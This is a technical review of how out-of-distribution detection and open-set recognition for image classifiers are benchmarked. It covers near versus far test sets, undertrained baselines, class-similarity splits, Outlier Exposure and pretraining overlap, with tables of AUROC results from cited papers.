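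Overlapping classes are easy to remove, but TinyImageNet may also differ slightly from CIFAR-10 in style. The semantic-coherence benchmark moves the 1,207 images to the familiar set, on the grounds that they look almost the same as CIFAR-10's. Its own results cast some doubt on this. An ordinary classifier's accuracy falls from 95.0% on CIFAR-10's test images to 92.5% when the extra images are included, which implies an accuracy of about 72% on the extra images. Moving them also raised ODIN's FPR95 from 49.9% to 55.0%, probably because less familiar-looking images lower the threshold needed to accept 95% of the familiar set.

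The far group is uneven too. In the same study, MSP had an AUROC of 87.4% on CIFAR-100 and 87.3% on TinyImageNet, the near sets. On the far sets, it scored 88.0% on Places365, 90.8% on Textures and 92.7% on SVHN, so Places365 was almost as hard as the near sets. With the energy score, Textures (80.7%) was harder than TinyImageNet (81.7%). The labels "near" and "far" describe how researchers chose the images, and only roughly indicate how hard they are to detect. For ImageNet classifiers, Zhang and colleagues considered the line hard to draw from class names because the 1,000 training classes are so diverse.

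### What one point of AUROC is worth

In Wang and colleagues' tests, the max logit averaged an AUROC of 94.4% over the six sets, compared with 93.4% for MSP. The share of wrongly ordered pairs therefore fell from 6.6% to 5.6%, a reduction of about 15%. The improvement is modest, but switching takes no extra work because both scores come from the same network.

The average gain depends heavily on which test sets are included. The max logit gained 1.5 points on cropped LSUN but 0.2 on Textures. The two LSUN sets and iSUN, all scene sets, accounted for two-thirds of the total gain, while the other three sets averaged a gain of 0.6 points. A researcher could therefore raise the average by adding scene sets or lower it by dropping them.

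A one-point difference is also small compared with other sources of variation. Repairing LSUN lowered MSP by 3.2 points. When Tack and colleagues trained the same ordinary classifier five times, its AUROC on individual sets had standard deviations of 0.3 to 0.9 points. This variation partly cancels when two scores use the same network, as MSP and the max logit do, but not when a new training method is compared with an old one. A one-point gain from a single run of each method is therefore weak evidence.

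Results close to 100% are the hardest to interpret. MSP, the max logit and the energy score averaged 98.57%, 98.58% and 98.57% on networks trained with outlier images. The suite is saturated for these networks and can't be used to rank the three scores. Another full point would remove about 70% of the remaining errors, but some of those errors may be images that do show a training class.

A harder test can also saturate quickly. In 2021, the best average FPR95 on the semantically coherent version of the CIFAR-10 suite was 36.2%. *Uncertainty-Aware Optimal Transport for Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023) reported 8.5%. The unlabelled TinyImageNet images that the benchmark supplies for training include novel classes from one of the test sets, so the improvement may partly reflect familiarity with those classes.

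### Measuring novelty by degrees

Long, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, object to any sharp line between familiar and novel. They compare the problem of drawing that line to the sorites paradox, which asks how many grains of sand one can remove from a heap before it stops being a heap. "African bush elephant" is a different label from "African elephant", but a detector that treats the two alike has hardly made a mistake. They propose measuring how far each image lies from the training data.

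Their method uses CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. They wrote sets of captions that differed only in the object or only in the style, and used them to learn a transformation that puts object information in one half of CLIP's features and style information in the other. An image's semantic shift is its distance from nearby training images in the first half, and its covariate shift is the same distance in the second. They sorted 11.6 million images from ImageNet-21K, a larger version of the usual 1,000-class ImageNet, into eight levels of each shift. They then ran eight detectors on an ImageNet classifier.

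For most detectors, AUROC rose by nearly 40 points from the smallest semantic shift to the largest. A benchmark designer can therefore obtain almost any score by choosing how different the new classes are. Covariate shift, a change in image style, had a smaller effect and lowered AUROC for most detectors. MSP lost about two points with each level of shift. This seems to contradict the idea that a foreign style makes a test easy.

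However, the styles in ImageNet-21K are not very far from ordinary photographs. Long and colleagues also generated images in 51 styles, including papercut and stained glass, and several detectors did better as the style moved further from ordinary photographs. The Mahalanobis score gained 2.9 points per level of style and 2.7 per level of semantic shift, so it responded to style at least as strongly as to class. Mild changes of style seem to obscure the object, while drastic ones seem to make the image look novel because of the style itself. Most detectors also did better on generated images whose classes were close to the training classes. Long and colleagues suspect that the generator leaves its own patterns in the images, which would be a new version of the resizing problem.

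The grid is only as reliable as CLIP's separation of object from style. The style half should carry no information about the class, but predictions from it still matched the correct ImageNet class 7.3% of the time, compared with 0.1% for guessing. It is also hard to find images with one shift but not the other. At the lowest level of style shift, the grid has 472,201 images with the smallest semantic shift and only 898 with the largest.

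Other researchers use the relations between class names instead. *Toward a Realistic Benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) treats the scene classes of Places365 as familiar and ranks ImageNet classes by how similar they are to those scenes in WordNet. A similarity threshold then separates the ID classes from the OOD ones. The ranking needs some human judgement because Places365 labels are ordinary words that can match several WordNet meanings. The benchmark also offers a version with manual labels. *A Benchmark and Evaluation for Real-World Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Vision-Language Models* (2025) uses WordNet to make the task harder. It groups ImageNet's 1,000 classes under 558 parent classes and divides closely related ones between the familiar and novel sides. Both sides then come from ImageNet, which removes the most obvious clue in the far tests.

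### Adjacent tests

At the opposite extreme from SVHN, familiar and novel images are alike in almost everything except their class. Yang, Yu and Desell (2025), in *Can We Ignore Labels in Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, call testing on such images adjacent OOD detection. They hold out a random quarter of a dataset's classes as novel and train on the rest, using three different splits. One of their datasets shows faces with seven expressions, so the same face may appear in both the familiar and novel images with different expressions. The others contain 196 models of car and 101 kinds of food.

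The procedure is much like open-set recognition. What they add is a choice of datasets with very similar classes, and a theory of which detectors should fail. They were mainly interested in detectors trained without class labels, which had done well on standard benchmarks. Suppose an image consists of two independent parts, $x_1$ (whose face it is) and $x_2$ (its expression). If the training task depends only on $x_1$, and the network keeps nothing that the task doesn't need, then its features $z$ satisfy

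$$I(x_2; z) = 0$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. A detector that uses only $z$ cannot notice a new expression. Real image features are rarely fully independent and real networks keep some surplus information, so the theory predicts poor performance in practice, without fixing an exact score.

SimCLR trains a network to recognise altered copies of the same image, without labels. With a nearest-neighbour score, it had an AUROC of 52.0% on faces, 52.5% on cars and 61.1% on food. When the novel images came from CIFAR-10 instead, it scored 99.7%, 98.1% and 99.8%. The far test did not reveal that the detector could barely recognise novel facial expressions.

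Labels helped, but MSP on an ordinary classifier still reached only 70.8% on faces, 69.2% on cars and 78.8% on food. Its FPR95 was between 81% and 89%, compared with 95% for random scores. When Yang, Yu and Desell split CIFAR-10 in the same way, MSP reached 85.3% and SimCLR 77.6%, presumably because airplanes and dogs are easier to tell apart than two car models. Low adjacent scores therefore also depend on the choice of dataset. Two facial expressions can be so similar that people would disagree about the label, so no detector should be expected to reach 100% on faces.

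### Why far tests are still useful

The best argument for keeping the far sets is that a detector for animals and vehicles is unusable if it accepts house numbers, however well it does on subtler cases. Some methods do fail on the far sets. Tack and colleagues list results for two generative models that learn how probable each image is under the training data. On SVHN they had an AUROC of 8.3%, meaning they almost always rated house numbers as more probable than CIFAR-10's own images. On CIFAR-100 the same models scored 52.6% and 58.2%. From the CIFAR-100 results alone, a reader would know that the models were weak, but not that they could consistently rate novel images as more probable than familiar ones.

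Far tests can also reveal damage that other tests miss. Wang and colleagues retrained their CIFAR-10 classifier with Mixup, which blends pairs of training images and their labels. Classification accuracy rose slightly, from 95.5% to 95.8%, and the max logit's average on open-set tests hardly changed. But its average on the six far sets fell from 94.4% to 86.6%, a decline that a developer would have missed after dropping these sets as too easy.

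Passing a far test is much weaker evidence, as the SimCLR results show, but it may be enough for some uses. Yang, Yu and Desell accept detectors trained without labels where adjacent inputs are unlikely or where missing them does no harm. For example, a medical system that only has to detect that some disease is present can safely group a new disease with the known ones.

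## Open-set recognition: undertrained baselines and easy class splits

Open-set tests usually draw the known and unknown classes from the same dataset, which avoids most of the problems caused by taking novel inputs from a different one. Reported progress on these tests was still steep. On the TinyImageNet split, the specialised method OSRCI had an AUROC of 58.6% in 2018, and another, OpenHybrid, reached 79.3% in 2020. Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Set Recognition*, then got 83.0% from an ordinary classifier, mainly by training it properly.

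### The standard splits

The usual suite has six tests. MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10 are each split into six known classes and four unknown ones. CIFAR+10 and CIFAR+50 use four known classes from CIFAR-10 and 10 or 50 unknown classes from CIFAR-100. TinyImageNet, the hardest test, has 20 known classes and 180 unknown ones. Each score is an average over five random splits. Scores vary with the choice of classes. On TinyImageNet, the four methods that Vaze and colleagues examined had standard deviations of 1.4 to 3.0 AUROC points across the splits.

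The baseline in this literature is MSP on an ordinary classifier. *A Survey on Open-Set Image Recognition* (Sun and Dong, 2023) describes dozens of more elaborate methods. Some pull the features of each known class into a tight cluster, some flag images that a network reconstructs badly, and some generate artificial unknowns to train on. One of the strongest in 2021 was ARPL, which learns "reciprocal points" that represent what a class is not and scores an image by its distance from them. A variant, ARPL+CS, also trains on generated "confusing samples".

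### Why accuracy might help

Vaze and colleagues found that classifiers that were better at naming known classes also tended to be better at noticing unknown ones. Across the baseline, ARPL and ARPL+CS on the standard tests, AUROC had a correlation of 0.95 with closed-set accuracy, which is how often a classifier names the right class when every image belongs to a known one. The opposite result was also plausible, since a stronger classifier could be worse at noticing unknown classes if it is fitted too closely to the known ones.

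This figure pools several datasets, so it partly reflects that some are easy in both respects. Handwritten digits, for example, are simple to classify, and an unfamiliar digit is simple to spot. Better evidence comes from TinyImageNet alone, where the correlation was still 0.93 as a classifier was improved step by step.

Their theoretical argument concerns calibration. A classifier is perfectly calibrated if the predictions it makes with confidence $p$ are right a share $p$ of the time:

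$$P(\hat{y} = y \mid f(x) = p) = p$$

Cross-entropy, the usual training loss, is lowest when predicted probabilities match the true ones, so a classifier that minimised it on unlimited data would be perfectly calibrated. If a low test error means that a real classifier is close to this ideal, more accurate classifiers should be better calibrated. Their low confidence would then be a more reliable sign that a prediction is wrong, including when the input belongs to an unknown class.

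The argument is incomplete because calibration describes predictions on known classes and does not constrain how a classifier treats a class it has never seen. Calibration also depends on the values of the probabilities, whereas AUROC depends only on their order.

A second explanation seems more convincing because it rests on a measurement. The logit of a class is the dot product of that class's weights and the image's features, $f_k(x) = w_k \cdot h(x)$. Training can lower the loss on a clear image by making its feature vector longer. On an ambiguous image, a longer vector can also raise the logits of the wrong classes, so the network learns to keep it short. Vaze and colleagues tracked a CIFAR-10 network during training and found that its feature vectors grew much longer for known classes than for unknown ones. The max logit keeps this difference in length, while softmax cancels much of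 it.

### Retraining the baseline

If accuracy and detection go together, ordinary improvements in training should produce a better detector. Vaze and colleagues kept the small network that earlier papers had used but trained it for 600 epochs, or passes through the data. They used a better learning-rate schedule and stronger augmentation, which distorts the training images at random. On TinyImageNet they added label smoothing, which sets the target for the correct class below 100%. They also replaced MSP with the max logit, and they gave ARPL+CS the same kind of training. The AUROC scores, in per cent, were:

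| Test | Baseline, as reported | ARPL+CS, as reported | Baseline, retrained | ARPL+CS, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 97.8 | 99.7 | 99.3 | 99.2 |
| SVHN | 88.6 | 96.7 | 97.1 | 96.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 67.7 | 91.0 | 93.6 | 93.9 |
| CIFAR+10 | 81.6 | 97.1 | 97.9 | 98.1 |
| CIFAR+50 | 80.5 | 95.1 | 96.5 | 96.7 |
| TinyImageNet | 57.7 | 78.2 | 83.0 | 82.5 |
| Average | 79.0 | 93.0 | 94.6 | 94.5 |

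The baseline gained 15.6 points on average, 13.9 from training and 1.7 from the max logit. ARPL+CS had led the reported baseline by 14.0 points, but when both were trained similarly, the baseline led by 0.03 points. The baseline also took less time, at 2.5 hours per TinyImageNet split compared with 7.5 for ARPL+CS.

The TinyImageNet result breaks down as follows:

| Cumulative change | Accuracy | AUROC |
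|---|---|---|
| Baseline as reported, 30 epochs | – | 57.7% |
| 100 epochs | 64.3% | 68.9% |
| Max logit instead of MSP | 64.3% | 69.6% |
| 200 epochs and a better schedule | 77.7% | 74.8% |
| Stronger augmentation | 79.8% | 76.6% |
| 600 epochs | 82.5% | 78.2% |
| Learning-rate warm-up and label smoothing | 84.2% | 83.0% |

The largest step, 11.2 of the 25.3 points, required no modern technique. The old figure came from the 2018 paper that introduced OSRCI. According to the paper's public code, all its models were trained for only 30 epochs.

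The accuracy explanation does not fit the last step well. That step raised accuracy by 1.7 points and AUROC by 4.8, whereas the earlier 13.4-point gain in accuracy raised AUROC by only 5.2. Label smoothing probably helps detection on this dataset in some way that accuracy does not measure.

### How one weak baseline inflates later claims

The OSRCI paper at least gave its own method and the baseline equally short training. The inflation came when later papers trained new methods for longer and copied the baseline's old score. Their reported lead then combined two things:

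$$\text{reported lead} = \text{gain from better training} + \text{gain from the new method}$$

Papers often left out closed-set accuracy, so readers could not tell how much of a reported gain came from the new method and how much from a better-trained classifier. On TinyImageNet, a researcher whose method added nothing to a well-trained classifier could have reported a 25-point gain over the 57.7% baseline, and every new method compared with that baseline had the same advantage.

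The AUROC scores were sound, and detection of unknown classes on these tests did improve after 2018. However, standard classifier training could have produced most of the improvement, which researchers credited to specialised methods.

A comparison can also mislead when both methods are equally undertrained. OSRCI had beaten the baseline on all six tests, by 1.8 points on average. When Vaze and colleagues trained OSRCI's classifier for longer, OSRCI fell 6.2 points behind a retrained baseline that still used MSP. They didn't change OSRCI's image generator, so a better generator might have closed some of that gap.

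The rival method OpenHybrid has a reported score of 95.0% on CIFAR-10, still above the retrained baseline's 93.6%. Vaze and colleagues could not reproduce OpenHybrid's scores under their settings, probably because its developers had trained it for 10,000 epochs. The finding of no difference under equal training therefore comes mainly from the comparison with ARPL.

### Ranking unknown classes by difficulty

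The class splits can also make new classes easy to detect. A CIFAR+10 classifier trained on airplanes, cars, ships and trucks may have to flag bees and porcupines, which it could do from colours or backgrounds. When the training classes are few and unrelated, it is also unclear what counts as new. Vaze and colleagues describe a classifier trained on Labradors and British Shorthair cats. A poodle is new if the categories are breeds, but not if they are species.

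Their alternative, the Semantic Shift Benchmark, uses three datasets, each with classes that differ in a single respect (bird species, aircraft variant or car model), plus a larger test on ImageNet. It sorts the unknown classes by how similar they are to the known ones.

For the birds, annotators had marked each photograph for 312 attributes, such as a hooked bill or a yellow breast. The frequencies of these attributes give each species a vector $m$, scaled to length one. The difficulty of an unknown species $u$ is its similarity to the closest known species:

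$$\text{difficulty}(u) = \max_{c\,\in\,\text{known}} \; m_u \cdot m_c$$

Vaze and colleagues tried a million random choices of 100 known species and kept the one that gave the hardest splits. The aircraft labels form a hierarchy of manufacturer, family and variant. An unknown aircraft is easy if no known aircraft has the same manufacturer, and hard if it shares a manufacturer, and sometimes a family, with a known one. For cars, the hard classes match a known make and model but differ in body type or year, and no detector can separate two model years that look the same. Vaze and colleagues concede that the car rule is the least reliable, since names are a poor guide to appearance.

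For ImageNet, they kept the usual 1,000 classes as known and took unknown classes from a larger version of the dataset. They ranked each unknown class by the sum of its distances to all 1,000 known classes, measuring distance as the length of the path between two classes in the WordNet tree. They labeled 1,000 unknown classes with large sums "easy" and 1,000 with small sums "hard".

The sum is a cruder measure than the maximum used for birds. Suppose there are three known classes. An unknown class at distances 2, 12 and 12 from them has a total of 26, and another at 8, 8 and 8 has a total of 24. The sum would rank the second as harder, although the first is almost the same as one of the known classes.

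The rankings still separate easy classes from hard ones. With the max logit, AUROC was lower on the hard classes than on the easy ones by 9.0 points on birds, 8.4 on aircraft and 5.9 on ImageNet, where some of the "unknown" images also show known objects. ARPL's AUROC fell by 5.3 points from easy to hard on ImageNet. The plain classifier beat ARPL by 3.7 to 4.8 points on birds and aircraft, but ARPL led by 0.6 and 1.2 points on the two ImageNet splits.

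Researchers had usually described difficulty by "openness", which depends only on the number of classes. Bahavan, Seneviratne and Halgamuge (2025), in *SpHOR*, write it as

$$\text{openness} = 1 - \sqrt{\frac{N_{\text{train}}}{N_{\text{test}}}}$$

where $N_{\text{test}}$ counts known and unknown classes together. The standard tests already fit this measure badly. CIFAR+50 has an openness of 73% and TinyImageNet 68%, yet the retrained baseline scores 13.5 points higher on CIFAR+50.

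The ImageNet test gives a cleaner comparison because its easy and hard splits have the same openness, 29%. AUROC differs between them by 5 to 6 points. Vaze and colleagues also drew unknown classes at random, and increasing the number from 1,000 to 10,000 raised openness from 29% to 70% but lowered AUROC by only about 0.6 points.

A small effect was to be expected because, if every unknown class has the same number of images, the overall AUROC is the average of the per-class AUROCs, and a larger random sample of classes has the same expected average as a smaller one. Choosing unknown classes by their similarity to the known classes changes that average, so an open-set score means little without some indication of how similar they are.

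### Where the accuracy correlation breaks down

The link between accuracy and detection is weaker on ImageNet. Across several network designs, Vaze and colleagues found correlations of 0.88 on the hard split and 0.63 on the easy one, but within the ResNet family the correlations were 0.99 and 1.00. One exception to the trend, a vision transformer, was pretrained on data that included the unknown categories.

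In 2024, Wang and colleagues, who included Vaze and Han, reported that classification accuracy and detection performance were positively related on small datasets but inversely related on large ones. They state the inverse relation in a single sentence without a coefficient, so the evidence for it is weak. The small-scale results also include an exception, an ARPL+CS network that classified CIFAR-10 less accurately than an ordinary one (91.0% against 95.5%) but had a slightly higher average AUROC on foreign datasets with the max logit (95.1% against 94.4%).

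Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) ran a better-controlled test in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, comparing 56 ImageNet classifiers that shared the ResNet-50 design but were trained differently. They used 21 detectors and eight test sets of novel inputs, including the benchmark's hard ImageNet split. Detection improved with accuracy up to the standard model's 76.2%, with a rank correlation of 0.38. The correlation was −0.08 above that level and 0.04 over the whole range.

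Earlier studies often varied the network design as well, and Krumpl and colleagues argue that this mixed the effects of accuracy and capacity. That mixing may explain the near-perfect correlation among ResNets, if those networks differed mainly in size. The pattern also varies by detector. MSP improved steeply as accuracy rose to the standard level, while some detectors that alter a network's activations clearly declined beyond it. Li and colleagues found a similar turning point. Accuracy and AUROC were almost linearly related for weak and middling ImageNet models, but the results varied more above about 75% accuracy.

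Accuracy and detection also diverge under other kinds of training. In *When Accuracy Is Not Enough* (2026), several methods for learning from wrong labels reached similar accuracy on CIFAR-100 with heavy label noise, but their AUROCs differed widely. By contrast, *A Baseline Study and Benchmark for Few-Shot Open-Set Action Recognition* (2026) found that accuracy and detection rose together in video recognition from a few examples per class, and that the plain baseline was competitive.

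These results weaken the case that higher accuracy explains better detection, so a developer can't assume that another point of accuracy will improve detection. They don't show that the specialised methods are better after all, because the retraining experiment compared detectors directly, and its result holds whether or not accuracy was the cause.

### Newer methods against the strong baseline

SpHOR, which Bahavan and colleagues proposed in 2025, trains the features before the classifier and pushes the classes towards perpendicular directions on a sphere. It beats the retrained baseline by an average of 1.0 point on five of the standard tests, and by 84.1% to 83.0% on TinyImageNet. The results table still lists the old baseline score of 57.7%.

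The lead looks much larger on the Semantic Shift Benchmark, but it depends on the baseline. The table gives AUROC in per cent on the easy and hard splits. The published car scores come from Wang and colleagues' later run, and the other published scores come from Vaze and colleagues.

| | Birds | Aircraft | Cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong baseline, published | 88.3 / 79.3 | 90.7 / 82.3 | 94.0 / 82.2 |
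| Strong baseline, re-run for the SpHOR paper | 83.2 / 74.0 | 85.2 / 73.7 | 84.0 / 76.6 |
| SpHOR, pretrained on ImageNet | 91.7 / 83.3 | 91.5 / 81.1 | 94.1 / 83.1 |
| SpHOR, no pretraining | 87.5 / 77.5 | 89.7 / 81.5 | 93.0 / 81.1 |
| SpHOR, re-run for the SmoothOperator paper | 82.2 / 70.9 | 85.9 / 76.9 | 90.4 / 81.2 |
| Best score in the SmoothOperator paper | 83.2 / 72.6 | 87.0 / 78.0 | 91.0 / 81.6 |

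The pretrained version of SpHOR leads the re-run baseline by 8.0 points on average and the published one by 1.3. The re-run classifier correctly classified 89.3% of known cars, against 97.1% for the original, so it was again a weak baseline. The SpHOR team re-ran the baseline with the original settings but could not obtain the original starting weights, which were trained on scene photographs, so they used ImageNet weights instead. Vaze and colleagues had avoided ImageNet because it shares classes with these datasets. SpHOR's one clear advantage over the published baseline is on birds, and some of that may come from the pretraining. Without pretraining, SpHOR scores below the published baseline on all six splits, though starting from random weights puts it at a disadvantage.

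In *SmoothOperator*, Bahavan, Xia and colleagues (2026) adjust the amount of label smoothing for each training image. They compare each method fairly, with and without the adjustment over three runs, but the effect is small, averaging 0.4 points for SpHOR with the max logit. Their best scores on the six splits are all 0.7 to 6.7 points below the published baseline. They trained for 200 epochs instead of 600, and their most accurate bird classifier was right 77.3% of the time, compared with 86.2% for the original baseline.

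Two rows of the table show the same method, SpHOR with the max logit, in papers from overlapping teams. Their AUROC scores on birds differ by 9.5 points on the easy split and 12.4 on the hard one. The second paper used scene photographs for pretraining and a different training schedule. Those choices moved the score by more than 5.2 points, the largest AUROC gain that SpHOR's developers report on the benchmark.

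## Detectors that had already seen the novel classes

A network pretrained on millions of images may already have learned the classes that a test counts as novel. Some researchers also deliberately train detectors on unfamiliar images. Both practices can raise AUROC by more than ten points on standard tests, and researchers disagree about how much of that rise is progress in detecting novelty.

### Outlier Exposure

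Hendrycks and colleagues introduced Outlier Exposure in 2018. The classifier trains on its familiar images as usual, but also on an auxiliary set of other images, for which it should spread its probability evenly over all the classes. With $p_k(x)$ for the probability of class $k$ and $K$ for the number of classes, the training loss is

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\,\sim\,\text{familiar}}\big[-\log p_y(x)\big] \;+\; \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{x'\sim\,\text{auxiliary}}\Big[-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log p_k(x')\Big]$$

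The left-hand term is the ordinary classification loss. The right-hand term is smallest when every class gets a probability of $1/K$, and $\lambda$ sets its weight (0.5 in the image experiments). In the earlier example, the classifier gave a photograph probabilities of 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04 for cat, dog and horse. If that photograph came from the auxiliary set, the right-hand term would be 1.84, and an even split would lower it to log 3, or 1.10. A classifier trained this way should give a low MSP to unfamiliar images in general, if what it learns from the auxiliary images carries over.

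The auxiliary images for the CIFAR classifiers came from 80 Million Tiny Images, the web collection from which CIFAR's images were drawn. Hendrycks and colleagues removed every image that appears in CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, but they do not mention removing whole classes, so a CIFAR-10 classifier could still be trained on other photographs of CIFAR-100's classes.

Such overlap can't explain some of Hendrycks and colleagues' results. With only natural images as auxiliary data, a house-number classifier improved from 96.4% to 99.8% AUROC at detecting icons and emojis. A CIFAR-10 classifier improved from 79.9% to 99.8% at detecting random noise. They concluded that the auxiliary images need not resemble the test images.

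The method helped much less when the novel classes were close to the familiar ones. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar set and CIFAR-100 as the novel one, AUROC rose from 87.9% to 93.3%, but with the sets swapped, it rose only from 75.4% to 75.7%. For a Places365 classifier exposed to ImageNet images, AUROC rose from 61.5% to 63.1% on 69 other scene types and from 66.6% to 91.4% on textures.

### From CIFAR-10 to harder tests

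In the comparison by Wang and colleagues, the CIFAR-10 networks that scored near the maximum on the six foreign datasets did so because of Outlier Exposure. Wang and colleagues also tried a different auxiliary set, YFCC-15M, which contains 15 million web photographs. The table gives AUROC with the max logit score, and its last four rows are open-set tests.

| Novel images | No auxiliary images | 300,000 Tiny Images | YFCC-15M |
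|---|---|---|---|
| Six foreign datasets, average | 94.4% | 98.6% | 97.6% |
| Held-out CIFAR-10 classes | 92.5% | 96.3% | 90.4% |
| CIFAR+10 | 95.6% | 99.3% | 93.5% |
| CIFAR+50 | 91.8% | 98.7% | 89.3% |
| Held-out TinyImageNet classes | 81.3% | 80.2% | 81.4% |

On the three CIFAR open-set tests, using Tiny Images as the auxiliary set raised AUROC by 3.7 to 6.9 points, while using YFCC-15M lowered it by about 2 points. The novel images in those tests come from the same collection as Tiny Images. On TinyImageNet, whose images come from elsewhere, neither set made much difference.

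The near-perfect average also depends on the training settings and the choice of familiar set. With the official training settings for Outlier Exposure, the average on the six foreign datasets was only 88.0%. When CIFAR-100 was the familiar set, the average was 79.6% with Outlier Exposure and 79.8% without it. Outlier Exposure gained 9.1 points on both SVHN and Textures, but lost between 5.2 and 8.4 points on iSUN and the two LSUN sets.

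Wang and colleagues then ran experiments on ImageNet and the fine-grained tests of the Semantic Shift Benchmark. They used a larger network, ResNet-50, with either Places scenes or YFCC-15M as auxiliary images. Each pair of scores is for the easy and hard splits.

| Novel classes | No auxiliary images | Places | YFCC-15M |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 80.3 / 75.1 | 82.4 / 75.6 | 79.4 / 72.6 |
| Birds | 88.3 / 79.3 | 79.2 / 73.8 | 75.2 / 70.3 |
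| Cars | 94.0 / 82.2 | 91.0 / 78.7 | 84.0 / 71.3 |
| Aircraft | 90.7 / 82.6 | 88.4 / 79.2 | 74.2 / 66.6 |
| Average | 84.1 | 81.0 | 74.2 |

The last row averages the individual scores. The paper reports slightly lower averages for Outlier Exposure (80.8% with Places and 71.1% with YFCC-15M), which do not match its own individual scores.

Wang and colleagues conclude that Outlier Exposure struggles at scale, but scale may not be the main reason. On ImageNet, the largest of the four tests, the Places version beat the plain classifier on both splits. The biggest losses were on birds, cars and aircraft, where the novel classes differ from the familiar ones in small details that a detector is unlikely to learn from photographs of scenes.

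### Overlap in feature space

To explain the contrast, Wang and colleagues measured how close the auxiliary images were to the test images. They took the features of each novel image, scaled to length one, and found its nearest neighbours among the auxiliary images. With $z_i$ for the features of novel image $i$ and $a_{ij}$ for those of its $j$-th nearest auxiliary image, the distance between the two sets is

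$$D = \frac{1}{nm}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{m} d(z_i, a_{ij})$$

where $n$ is the number of novel images and $m$ the number of neighbours. Detection was better when this distance was small, and a second distance measure gave the same pattern. Wang and colleagues also searched the familiar and auxiliary images together for the nearest neighbours of individual test images. For the small-scale tests the neighbours they retrieved were auxiliary images, but for the ImageNet-scale tests this was not consistently so. They attribute the method's strong results on existing benchmarks largely to this overlap.

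Overlap here means similar features, which doesn't require shared classes. Wang and colleagues had removed the Places and LSUN classes from their Tiny Images set. The direction of cause is also uncertain. They retrieved the neighbours with networks that had already undergone Outlier Exposure, which teaches a network to respond the same way to everything unfamiliar. The training itself may therefore place the novel images a network detects well near the auxiliary images. The comparison between Tiny Images and YFCC-15M is stronger evidence because only the auxiliary set changed.

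### A shared source without shared classes

Zhang and colleagues tried to prevent this kind of leak in version 1.5 of OpenOOD. In the first version, some auxiliary classes were also test classes, which they say turned detection into "a trivial supervised classification problem". The new version requires the auxiliary and test classes to be disjoint. For CIFAR classifiers, the auxiliary set is TIN-597, made from ImageNet classes that are not in the tests. However, TinyImageNet, one of the near-OOD test sets, also comes from ImageNet.

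*RankOOD*, a paper from the 2026 computer vision conference CVPR, lists results for 35 earlier methods alongside its own, and these results show the consequences. The table compares MSP on an ordinary classifier with Outlier Exposure. NINCO is a set of hand-checked novel images for ImageNet, and SSB-hard is the hard ImageNet split of the Semantic Shift Benchmark.

| Familiar classes | Novel images | MSP | Outlier Exposure |
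|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet | 88.9% | 99.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 87.2% | 90.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet | 82.1% | 99.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 78.5% | 76.7% |
| 200 ImageNet classes | SSB-hard | 80.4% | 82.3% |
| 200 ImageNet classes | NINCO | 86.3% | 87.4% |

With a CIFAR-100 classifier, Outlier Exposure is almost perfect on TinyImageNet but worse than the baseline on CIFAR-10. The most likely explanation is that the network learned to recognise ImageNet's photographs. This helps when the familiar images come from CIFAR and the novel ones from ImageNet, but not when both come from the CIFAR family or when the familiar classes are from ImageNet, as in the last two rows. The 3.3-point gain on CIFAR-100 is more convincing because the detector could not have identified the novel images by their source.

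*RankOOD* introduces a method that checks whether an image produces the usual order of classes, from most to least probable. It reports an average FPR95 of 44.8% across three near-OOD benchmarks, against 34.3% for Outlier Exposure, but discounts Outlier Exposure's result as "biased toward seen outliers". It then claims the best result among methods that use no outliers. The objection is sound for the two CIFAR benchmarks. Without TinyImageNet in those two, the average becomes 50.1% for Outlier Exposure, 47.1% for *RankOOD* and 55.6% for MSP. Outlier Exposure's advantage over MSP shrinks from 18.3 points to 5.5. Averaging over two novel datasets had hidden that nearly all of this advantage came from TinyImageNet.

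The paper is less consistent on the 200-class ImageNet benchmark, where it treats Outlier Exposure as the strongest rival and reports that its own method achieves a 4.3% relative improvement over it.

### Pretrained networks

Pretraining can unintentionally expose a network to the novel classes. In *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan (2021) took networks pretrained on ImageNet-21K, trained them further on CIFAR-100, and used CIFAR-10 as the source of novel images. The best earlier AUROC on this test was about 85%. A vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches, reached 95.5% with the Mahalanobis score, and a transformer-ResNet hybrid reached 96.2%.

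ImageNet-21K has many classes of dogs, cats, birds, trucks and other things that CIFAR-10 contains. The pretrained networks had therefore learned to name most of the "novel" objects before the test. But exposure alone cannot account for the scores, because other networks with the same pretraining did much worse:

| Network | Accuracy on CIFAR-100 | AUROC, Mahalanobis | AUROC, MSP |
|---|---|---|---|
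| ResNet-50 | 87.0% | 81.7% | 81.2% |
| ResNet-101, three times as wide | 91.6% | 90.1% | 83.7% |
| MLP-Mixer | 90.4% | 95.3% | 90.2% |
| Vision transformer | 91.0% | 95.5% | 91.9% |
| Transformer–ResNet hybrid | 91.7% | 96.2% | 92.1% |

The wide ResNet-101 classified CIFAR-100 slightly better than the vision transformer but scored 5.4 points lower at detection. Fort and colleagues also tested the effect of labels in pretraining. A transformer that they describe as pretrained on ImageNet-21K without labels had an AUROC of 88.8%. One pretrained with labels, and stopped early so that its accuracy was about the same, had an AUROC of 93.1%. Pretraining with labels seems to improve detection, though both networks beat the earlier record.

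They then gave the network a few labelled examples of the novel classes. One image from each of CIFAR-10's ten classes raised the hybrid's AUROC to 98.7%, and ten images from each raised it to 99.5%. With these examples, the task is close to ordinary classification with ten extra classes.

For comparison, Fort and colleagues sorted CIFAR-10 images from CIFAR-100 images by eye and estimated their own AUROC at 96%. People who do this task already know what the objects are, such as trucks, and only check whether each one is on a list. That is also a reasonable description of what the pretrained network does.

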